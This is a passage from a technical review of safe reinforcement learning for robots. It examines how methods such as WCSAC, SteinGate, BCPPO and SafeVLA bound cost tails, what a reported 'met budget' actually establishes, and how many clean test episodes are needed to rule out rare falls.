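Researchers have tried to limit the tail directly for years. WCSAC, which dates from 2021, originally trained a critic to predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of future cost and assumed that costs follow a normal distribution. For the worst tenth, this gives

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}\approx\mu+1.755\,\sigma$$

The assumption can make the estimate too low or too high. A policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise has μ = 10 and σ = 30, so the formula gives 63 when the true value is 100. For a policy that costs 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and nothing otherwise, the formula gives 299 when the true value is 250. A later version of WCSAC avoids the assumption by predicting quantiles. TRC, another early method, builds a CVaR limit into trust-region updates like those of CPO.

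In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tests, the original form of WCSAC kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,756. It also did so on Ant, but with a return of −683. On Hopper, however, the worst tenth had an average cost of 180. A CVaR term in the training objective therefore doesn't ensure a low CVaR in tests. One reason is that the critic learns from discounted costs, while test costs are not discounted.

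Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, avoid estimating the tail. Their method checks whether recent costs look like those of an acceptable policy:

1. It divides each episode cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. With a budget of 25, a cost of 5 becomes 0.2, and any cost of 25 or more becomes 1.
2. It compares the batch with a reference distribution that the designer has chosen. This specifies how many episodes should cost nothing, how many may reach the cap and how the rest should be spread in between.
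3. It adds a multiple of the mismatch to the risk that the reference distribution itself carries.
4. If the total is below a threshold, the next update improves reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost.

Therefore, no single update trades reward off against cost, whereas updates in a Lagrangian method do. But because of the cap, the check counts an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 1,000, as a chance constraint would.

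Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with CPO, with Sootla and colleagues' Sauté, and with Simmer, a relative of Sauté that changes the budget gradually during training. They also included EVO, which fits a statistical model of extreme values to the highest costs. Each method had six training runs of ten million steps. The table gives the share of episodes within a budget of 25 over the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes:

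| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26%, 19.2 | 26%, 22.9 | 78%, 47.2 | 58%, 18.2 |
| Sauté | 56%, 14.3 | 58%, 17.5 | 99%, 41.3 | 99.8%, 14.3 |
| Simmer | 86%, 12.3 | 70%, 15.6 | 92%, 40.8 | 98%, 14.5 |
| EVO | 99%, 3.7 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99%, 44.3 | 99.5%, 15.6 |
| SteinGate | 99%, 9.8 | 99.8%, 12.7 | 99%, 46.2 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate is clearly better than EVO here, with about the same share of safe episodes and a higher return on every task. The paper states that SteinGate also consistently earns more than Sauté and Simmer, but its figures show this only for the two Circle tasks. On the Goal tasks, Sauté and Simmer both earned more than SteinGate in their safe episodes, although far fewer of their episodes were safe. Sauté is designed to keep cost within the budget almost surely, yet 44% of its PointGoal1 episodes exceeded it.

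CPO exceeded the budget in about three quarters of episodes on both Goal tasks. This is weak evidence against the expected budget itself, because the paper's training curves show CPO's average cost close to or above the limit, so CPO again did not reliably meet the constraint on average cost.

SteinGate stayed within the same budget in 98.7% of PointGoal1 episodes and still reached goals, which suggests that Tetteh and Fleming's failures may be avoidable. It is unclear whether SteinGate would pass their test. If 1.3% of episodes exceed the budget, the average cost of the worst tenth could be anywhere from about 3 to about 150, depending on the cost of those episodes.

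### Disagreement between critics

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses a less direct signal. It trains five critics to predict future cost, each on its own random selection of the data, and penalises actions on which their predictions differ. Differing predictions suggest that the robot has little experience of a situation, which may well be where rare accidents happen, but they do not measure how much costs vary between episodes. All five critics could predict an average cost of 20 for an action whose cost is 0 nine times out of ten and 200 the tenth time.

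The penalty also depends on the mean budget, because BCPPO multiplies it by the ordinary Lagrangian penalty λ. When λ is zero, the added penalty has no effect. Across the final runs, λ was above zero in only 14% of recorded updates, and in 0.1% of those on the Ant task.

Hou and colleagues trained seven algorithms on five tasks, with five runs each. Three of the algorithms limit mean cost (PPO-Lag, CPO and FOCOPS). Three others target the high-cost tail: WCSAC, CPPO (which gives extra weight to the highest-cost training episodes) and QR PPO (which predicts cost quantiles). Of the 175 final policies, 18 had a mean cost within the budget but a tail cost above it. The tail was the worst 5% of 20 test episodes, which is one episode.

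BCPPO did best on Push1, where it had the highest return and the lowest tail of all seven. These are its results beside two methods that limit the mean, with costs per time step and a budget of 0.65:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst episode | Worst episode ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 0.72 | 0.098 | 0.198 | 2.0 |
| CPO | 0.31 | 0.691 | 1.464 | 2.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.41 | 0.435 | 1.332 | 3.1 |

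PPO-Lag met the budget on average, but its worst episode reached twice the budget, a violation that the mean can hide. The new method, BCPPO, had a seventh of CPO's cost in both its worst and its average episode, so it reduced cost overall but did little to narrow the relative spread.

Shorter training runs without the disagreement penalty support the same conclusion. Removing the penalty raised the cost of the worst episode slightly on Push1, from 0.515 to 0.550, but lowered it on Button1, from 0.414 to 0.356. On Goal1, CPPO had nearly the same return as BCPPO (17.1 against 17.4), and the cost of its worst episode was less than a third of BCPPO's. Hou and colleagues present their method as a practical compromise with no safety guarantee.

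### A budget for robots that follow instructions

Researchers have also applied expected cost budgets to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bowl and pick it up", and output robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a model trained to imitate expert demonstrations and trained it further in simulated homes with a Lagrangian method. A violation costs 1, whether the robot gets stuck in a corner, hits something it saw a moment ago, damages fragile objects, knocks down something precariously placed or touches dangerous equipment.

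They set the budget at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a similar model that its developers trained only to succeed at the task. This is convenient, but it bases the limit on how clumsy an unconstrained robot is and not on how much harm anyone would accept. These are the average costs and success rates in testing:

| Task | FLaRe: cost, success | SafeVLA: cost, success |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4, 82% | 1.9, 87% |
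| Pick up an object | 7.1, 91% | 0.4, 93% |
| Find and pick up | 43.4, 61% | 8.1, 64% |

The paper highlights an 83.58% reduction in total cost over the three tasks. Because it is a total, this figure mostly reflects the last task, which had the highest cost. Even so, the improvement is large and did not reduce success.

Costs also fell in the most extreme episodes, although the constraint limits only the average. Zhang and colleagues report that training eliminated episodes with a cost above 10 and cut the highest cost to a 35th of FLaRe's. They don't name the task, and the claim can hardly apply to finding and picking up an object, where the average cost was 8.1. When they tested instructions that the robots could almost never complete, FLaRe's average cost was 71.68 and SafeVLA's was 2.20.

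The videos on the *SafeVLA* project page suggest why. In the highest-cost failures, the robot was often trapped in a corner or against furniture and kept driving into it, adding a violation with each collision. This behavior raises both the mean and the tail, so training with a limit on the mean strongly discourages it. The same limit is much less likely to eliminate a single rare accident, which adds almost nothing to the mean.

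A combined budget can hide an increase in one type of violation. Total cost fell from 12.01 under FLaRe to 1.77, but the cost of touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065 per episode. These last two numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance, and both are below the original model's 0.218. Still, a limit on the total alone would allow a robot to touch a hot stove more often if it bumped into fewer walls.

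The averages also depended on how the simulated homes looked. When the researchers changed only the colours in the scenes, SafeVLA's costs on the three tasks rose to 3.1, 1.8 and 15.3. These were still far below FLaRe's costs in the original scenes, but they were above a fifth of FLaRe's test costs, or about 2.5, 1.4 and 8.7. A robot that meets its budget in one set of homes may therefore exceed it in another.

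Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up policy on a two-armed physical robot. They describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation and provide videos but no count of violations. The trial therefore shows that the policy can run on hardware, but it gives little evidence of how often the policy fails there.

Later work has moved partly away from the expected budget. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps a constrained problem but trains on future safety costs predicted by a video model. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective, and adds explicit constraints while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes a similar criticism and learns to estimate where the robot can still operate safely. Its training maximises reward inside that region and switches to recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, its cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's,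 and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. These figures are also benchmark averages, so they don't show how the remaining cost was spread across episodes.

### Simulated violations and physical damage

None of the costs above measures damage to a robot. A hazard in PointGoal1 is a marked area, and a robot that drives into it comes out unchanged. A cost of 139 could come from 139 time steps spent in one such area, which on a real floor could be harmless or could mean that the robot had been standing in water. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, the rare high-cost event occurs when the length of the robot's observation vector exceeds 15. They call this a stress test, not a model of a physical hazard. Zhang and colleagues note that broken glassware in a laboratory is worse than a dropped cup at home, but give all violations the same cost for simplicity.

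The ratio of the worst tenth to the mean is also a poor guide to how often a robot falls. Suppose a fall costs 1 and ends the episode. If a robot falls in fewer than a tenth of episodes, the worst tenth averages exactly ten times the mean. A robot that falls in 5% of episodes has the same ratio as one that falls in 0.01%, although it falls 500 times as often.

For falls, a useful tail measurement would have to include severity, such as contact force or the cost of repair.

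## What a report of a met budget establishes

A paper may report that a robot met its cost budget d when any one of these is true:

1. The final policy's true average cost is at most d.
2. Every policy that the robot used during training had a true average cost of at most d.
3. Cost averaged at most d over the training run as a whole.
4. A sample of test episodes had an average cost of at most d.

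These come apart easily. Here are three possible training runs with a budget of 25:

| True average cost of the policies in the run | Final policy within 25 | Every policy within 25 | Average over training within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in the first half, 10 in the second | yes (10) | no | no (45) |
| Alternating between 0 and 50, ending at 50 | no (50) | no | yes (25) |
| 20 throughout | yes | yes | yes |

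A laboratory that trains in simulation can accept the first run, because only the final policy reaches a real robot, but a robot that learns by running its own motors would suffer all the damage from the first half of that run.

Testing the final policy adds uncertainty. Suppose the policy incurs a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its true average is 30 and it exceeds the budget. There is a 54% chance that a test of 20 episodes includes no costly episode, and the laboratory would then report an average cost of zero. If costly episodes instead make up 2% of the total, the true average is 20 and the policy meets the budget, but there is a 33% chance that the test includes at least one of them and gives an average of 50 or more.

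A policy trained with a budget may also fail to meet it, as most of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results showed. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated ant with PPO-Lagrangian and a cost limit of 25, then ran the fixed policy for 10,000 episodes. About 80% of the episodes had a cost above 100, so the average was at least 80. With a policy trained using TRPO-Lagrangian and the same limit, no episode's cost exceeded 100. Each algorithm had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about which is better.

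### Cautious policies that offset reckless ones

The alternating run in the table exaggerates a real behavior of Lagrangian methods. The penalty λ rises after high-cost episodes, the robot becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the robot becomes reckless again. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual theory for these methods limits the sum of violations over training, with cautious episodes counted as negative. A robot whose policy is unsafe in every second episode can therefore have a total of zero. The theory does cover a policy drawn at random from all those used in training, but it gives no such assurance to an engineer who installs the last one.

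They propose counting only the excess over the limit, so that driving too carefully in one episode cannot make up for hitting a wall in another. Their algorithm damps the oscillation. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

Even this stricter measure permits many unsafe policies. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) derives a limit on how many training episodes can use a policy that exceeds the budget by a given amount. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit grows with the square root of the total number of episodes. Training for 100 times as many episodes therefore reduces the permitted share of unsafe ones to a tenth but permits ten times as many of them, and a physical robot's damage depends on their number.

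Experiments that check every training policy have to estimate each one's average. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy counts as safe if its estimated average is within the limit. By that measure, the paper's method and CPO stayed safe during training on a navigation task, while a Lagrangian method violated the limit significantly whether λ started at 0 or 4.

### Noise in training and none in the test

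Laboratories often switch off a policy's random noise for testing, as Tetteh and Fleming did. This can make the robot safer or more dangerous than it was in training.

Suppose a robot drives towards a post, and its policy adds noise that shifts its path sideways by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The robot hits the post if it passes within 0.1 metres of the centre. This happens in 8% of episodes, so the policy meets a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode. If the noise is removed, the robot hits the post every time. On a narrow plank, removing the noise makes the robot safer, because noise can push it off while the mean action keeps it in the middle.

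Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, analyse the problem for a hybrid truck whose battery must end each trip at 55% charge, give or take 0.2 percentage points. They prove that

$$\text{violation without noise}\;\le\;\text{average violation with noise}\;+\;\tfrac12\,C\sum_t \sigma_t^2$$

where σ_t² is the total variance of the noise at step t and C limits how sharply the final charge curves as the actions change. If the charge responds to the actions in a straight line, C is zero, and switching off the noise does no harm. Otherwise the last term stays positive, because their training never lets the noise shrink to nothing. A policy that passes with noise therefore needs a separate test without it. Their own policy did well in such a test. In a representative training run, it ended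 within the band for all 32 trade-offs they tried between fuel, wear and emissions, on each of six driving cycles.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies the same switch for a Lagrangian method. Both analyses assume that outcomes change smoothly. This is reasonable for battery charge but not for a collision, where a few centimetres make the difference between no cost and the full cost.

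### Two layers of probability

The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier, covers every policy in training as well as the final one. The method draws many random models of how the robot might move, all consistent with what the designer knows in advance. It permits a policy only if the expected cost is below d, by a set margin, in every one of these models. If there are enough models, at least one is probably very close to the real robot, and the margin covers the remaining difference. The theorem can be written as

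$$\Pr_{\text{learning}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{episodes}}\big[C\mid\pi_n\big]\le d\ \text{ for every training episode } n\Big)\;\ge\;1-2\delta$$

The outer probability is over the randomness of learning, such as which models the method draws. The inner average is over the episodes a given policy could produce.

With δ = 0.025 and a budget of 0.01 falls per episode, at least 95% of training campaigns keep every policy's fall rate at or below 1%. A campaign of 500 episodes at that 1% rate will still almost certainly include a fall, so 95% is not the probability that the robot never falls. In the campaigns outside that 95%, the theorem does not limit the fall rate.

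*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a similar guarantee by considering the worst of all plausible models, which is hard to compute exactly. Both methods need a policy known to be safe before learning starts. *ACTSAFE* calls safety without any prior knowledge unrealistic, and notes that most constrained reinforcement learning methods do not ensure safety during learning.

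The number of models that the sampling theorem requires can be very large. It is roughly

$$M\;\ge\;\ln(1/\delta)\;\exp\!\Big(n_x\big(\tfrac12B^2+\varphi\big)\Big)$$

where n_x is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real robot may differ from the designer's prior model, and φ is larger when the designer wants a closer match. With seven state variables, B = 1, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 109,000 models. The simulated experiments that follow the theory most closely used 30. The paper reports that far fewer models than the theorem requires were enough in practice, which may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from tests.

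Those tests estimate each policy's average cost from a limited number of separate evaluation episodes. A comparison of ways to draw the models used five episodes per policy. If all five stay within budget, the policy could still exceed the budget in up to 45% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

The paper also describes a trial in which a remote-controlled race car had to drive round a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. The car started with 25,000 recorded time steps, about seven minutes of real driving, and then learned for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout, while a version that relied on the average prediction of its models had higher costs.

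This result is encouraging for learning on hardware, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. The car used five neural networks as its models, and the paper describes this version as an empirical heuristic without the theorem's guarantees. The published curve also averages over the three seeds. Costs of 0, 0 and 40 would average 13.3, which is within the budget even though the car in one of the three runs would have hit the tyres hard.

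### How many clean episodes are enough

Rare falls are hard to detect in small samples. If a robot falls once in 1,000 episodes, 99% of ten-episode batches contain no fall. In the rest, the measured fall rate is at least 10%, or 100 times the true rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, uses ten episodes per task. It warns that with so few episodes, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and it recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

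Suppose a test of n episodes contains no falls. If the true fall rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. The test rules out a rate of p with 95% confidence once that chance is 5% or less, so

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

| Fall rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Walking time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 1.7 hours |
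| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 166 hours |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, applies the same formula to typical hardware tests. Twenty trials with no failures rule out only failure rates above 13.9%, and 50 such trials rule out those above 5.8%.

A robot's true fall rate has to be well below the limit for it to be likely to pass. A robot that falls in 0.23% of episodes, less than a quarter of a 1% limit, has only an even chance of completing 299 episodes without a fall. A laboratory could plan a longer test that allows one fall, which takes 473 episodes for the same limit. It has to decide this beforehand, because extending the test after a fall until the robot passes would invalidate the calculation.

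The usual benchmark test of 100 episodes is slightly too short to establish even the benchmark's own budget of 25 without further knowledge of the robot. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and each step costs 0 or 1. If all 100 episodes are free of violations, they show with 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of episodes contain one. Each of those could cost up to 1,000, so the average could still be 29.5. Establishing the budget with the same confidence would take 119 episodes without a violation.

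GS and colleagues account for this uncertainty when deciding whether to accept a policy. They count an episode as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task or incurs a cost above 100, and they accept a policy only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. On a task with a simulated car, a TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, but they rejected it because the upper limit was 5.10%.

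### When episodes are not alike

The formula assumes that episodes are independent and that the fall rate stays the same. GS and colleagues can meet these assumptions in simulation by resetting everything and drawing fresh random conditions for each episode. *Physical AI* cautions that trials on a real robot may not be independent, because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously from one trial to the next.

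A robot might always fall on wet floors and never on dry ones. If one site in ten has a wet floor, the robot falls in 10% of episodes across all sites, but a laboratory that runs all 299 episodes at a single site has a 90% chance of seeing no falls. In this extreme case, the 299 episodes carry no more information than one.

A good result can also fail to hold when conditions change. On the car task, a PPO-Lagrangian policy exceeded a cost of 100 in 3.7% of episodes. When GS and colleagues added random sensor noise, scaled to 5% of each reading's range, the share rose to 18.5%. A confidence interval from the original 10,000 episodes would be narrow, but it would not account for the effect of the noise.

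The robot wears during the test, so 2,995 clean episodes describe its average behavior over 17 hours of walking, which may differ from its behavior when it leaves the laboratory. Repairs such as a new gearbox also change the robot slightly, so the test result may not describe it afterward.

A policy update is a more abrupt change. Strictly, it resets the count of clean episodes to zero, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy. If a robot updates its policy after every episode, a single clean episode rules out only fall rates above 95% for that policy. Claiming that every policy in training was safe therefore requires a theory of how policies resemble one another, and any such theory depends on its own assumptions.

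### A guarantee that needs 88,000 episodes

Mestres and colleagues set out such a theory for controllers that they then ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their framework can use a chance constraint on staying in the safe region for an entire episode. At each update, the algorithm computes the step that ordinary training would take. It takes that step if the estimated cost and its gradient indicate that the step is safe enough, and otherwise takes the closest step that is.

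Because the algorithm works from estimates, the true constraint value can go over the limit. If the initial policy is safe and certain conditions hold, Mestres and colleagues prove that over K updates, with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, the excess is never more than

$$b+\epsilon+\frac{\big(\sqrt{n_p}\,b'+\epsilon\big)^2}{2\alpha\,(\beta-Lh)}$$

Here b and b′ are the systematic errors (biases) in the estimated cost and its gradient, ε is the permitted sampling error, n_p is the number of parameters in the policy, and δ̄ is the chance that the estimates fail at any one update. The designer chooses α, β and the largest step size h, and L describes how quickly the gradient changes. Each update needs N episodes, and the part of the requirement that concerns the cost estimate is

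$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

If outcomes lie between −1 and 1 (so B = 1), ε is 0.01 and δ̄ is 0.05, this is 2 × 4.382/0.0001, or about 88,000 episodes. Each episode in these experiments lasts ten seconds, so one robot would have to run nonstop for about ten days before its first update.

A failure chance δ̄ of 0.05 per update is also far too high, because the guarantee falls to zero after 20 updates. The squatting policy took about 6,000 updates. To have 95% confidence in all of them, δ̄ must be 0.05/6,000, which raises the requirement to about 262,000 episodes per update, or some 500 years of squatting in total. The requirement for the gradient is much larger, because it grows with the number of policy parameters. The connections between the squatting policy's hidden layers alone account for 163,840 parameters. If each component of the gradient estimate also lies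 between −1 and 1, the gradient requires about 54 billion episodes per update, even with δ̄ at 0.05.

Numbers like these are why researchers train in simulation, where thousands of robots can run at once and falls do no damage. But the simulations did not meet the requirement either. Between updates, 4,096 simulated humanoids each took 24 steps, about half a second of movement. Together they took as many steps as there are in 200 full episodes. The cost estimate stopped at the end of each half-second segment, so it could not include later falls.

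Even meeting the sample requirement would not have been enough with the humanoid's settings, α = 0.00002 and β = 1. With no bias and ε = 0.01, the last term of the bound is at least 2.5. A probability can't exceed its limit by more than 1, so the bound would not rule out any violation.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They state that their experiments don't satisfy the conditions on the number of episodes and the step size, that they have no tight estimate of the biases, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The theory also doesn't directly cover the crawling task, in which they tightened the height limit during training.

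The experiments used the discounted substitute described earlier instead of the chance constraint, which tended to stall learning. The targets were violations in at most 10% of episodes for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. The substitute does not guarantee either target at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99.

The controllers still did well in simulation. The method had fewer episodes with violations than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the squatting task. Ordinary training with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was well chosen, but the right size varied from task to task.

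### From the simulator to the robot

The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid walked, squatted and crawled, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. This is an achievement for policies trained without real friction or delays, and it owes much to training with randomly varied pushes, friction and sensor errors. Mestres and colleagues provide videos of these runs but no count of hardware trials or violations, so readers cannot estimate either robot's failure rate from the published results.

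A violation rate from simulation is an average over the conditions the designers put into the simulator. More simulated episodes make that average more precise, but they don't account for a type of floor or a motor fault that the simulator leaves out. Simulation can still reduce hardware testing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated copies and corrects for the difference. The method reduces the number of hardware trials needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

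Directly testing a target as loose as 10% takes little time. Twenty-nine clean ten-second trials would show with 95% confidence that the target is met under the test conditions. They would take less than five minutes of movement, plus the time for resets.
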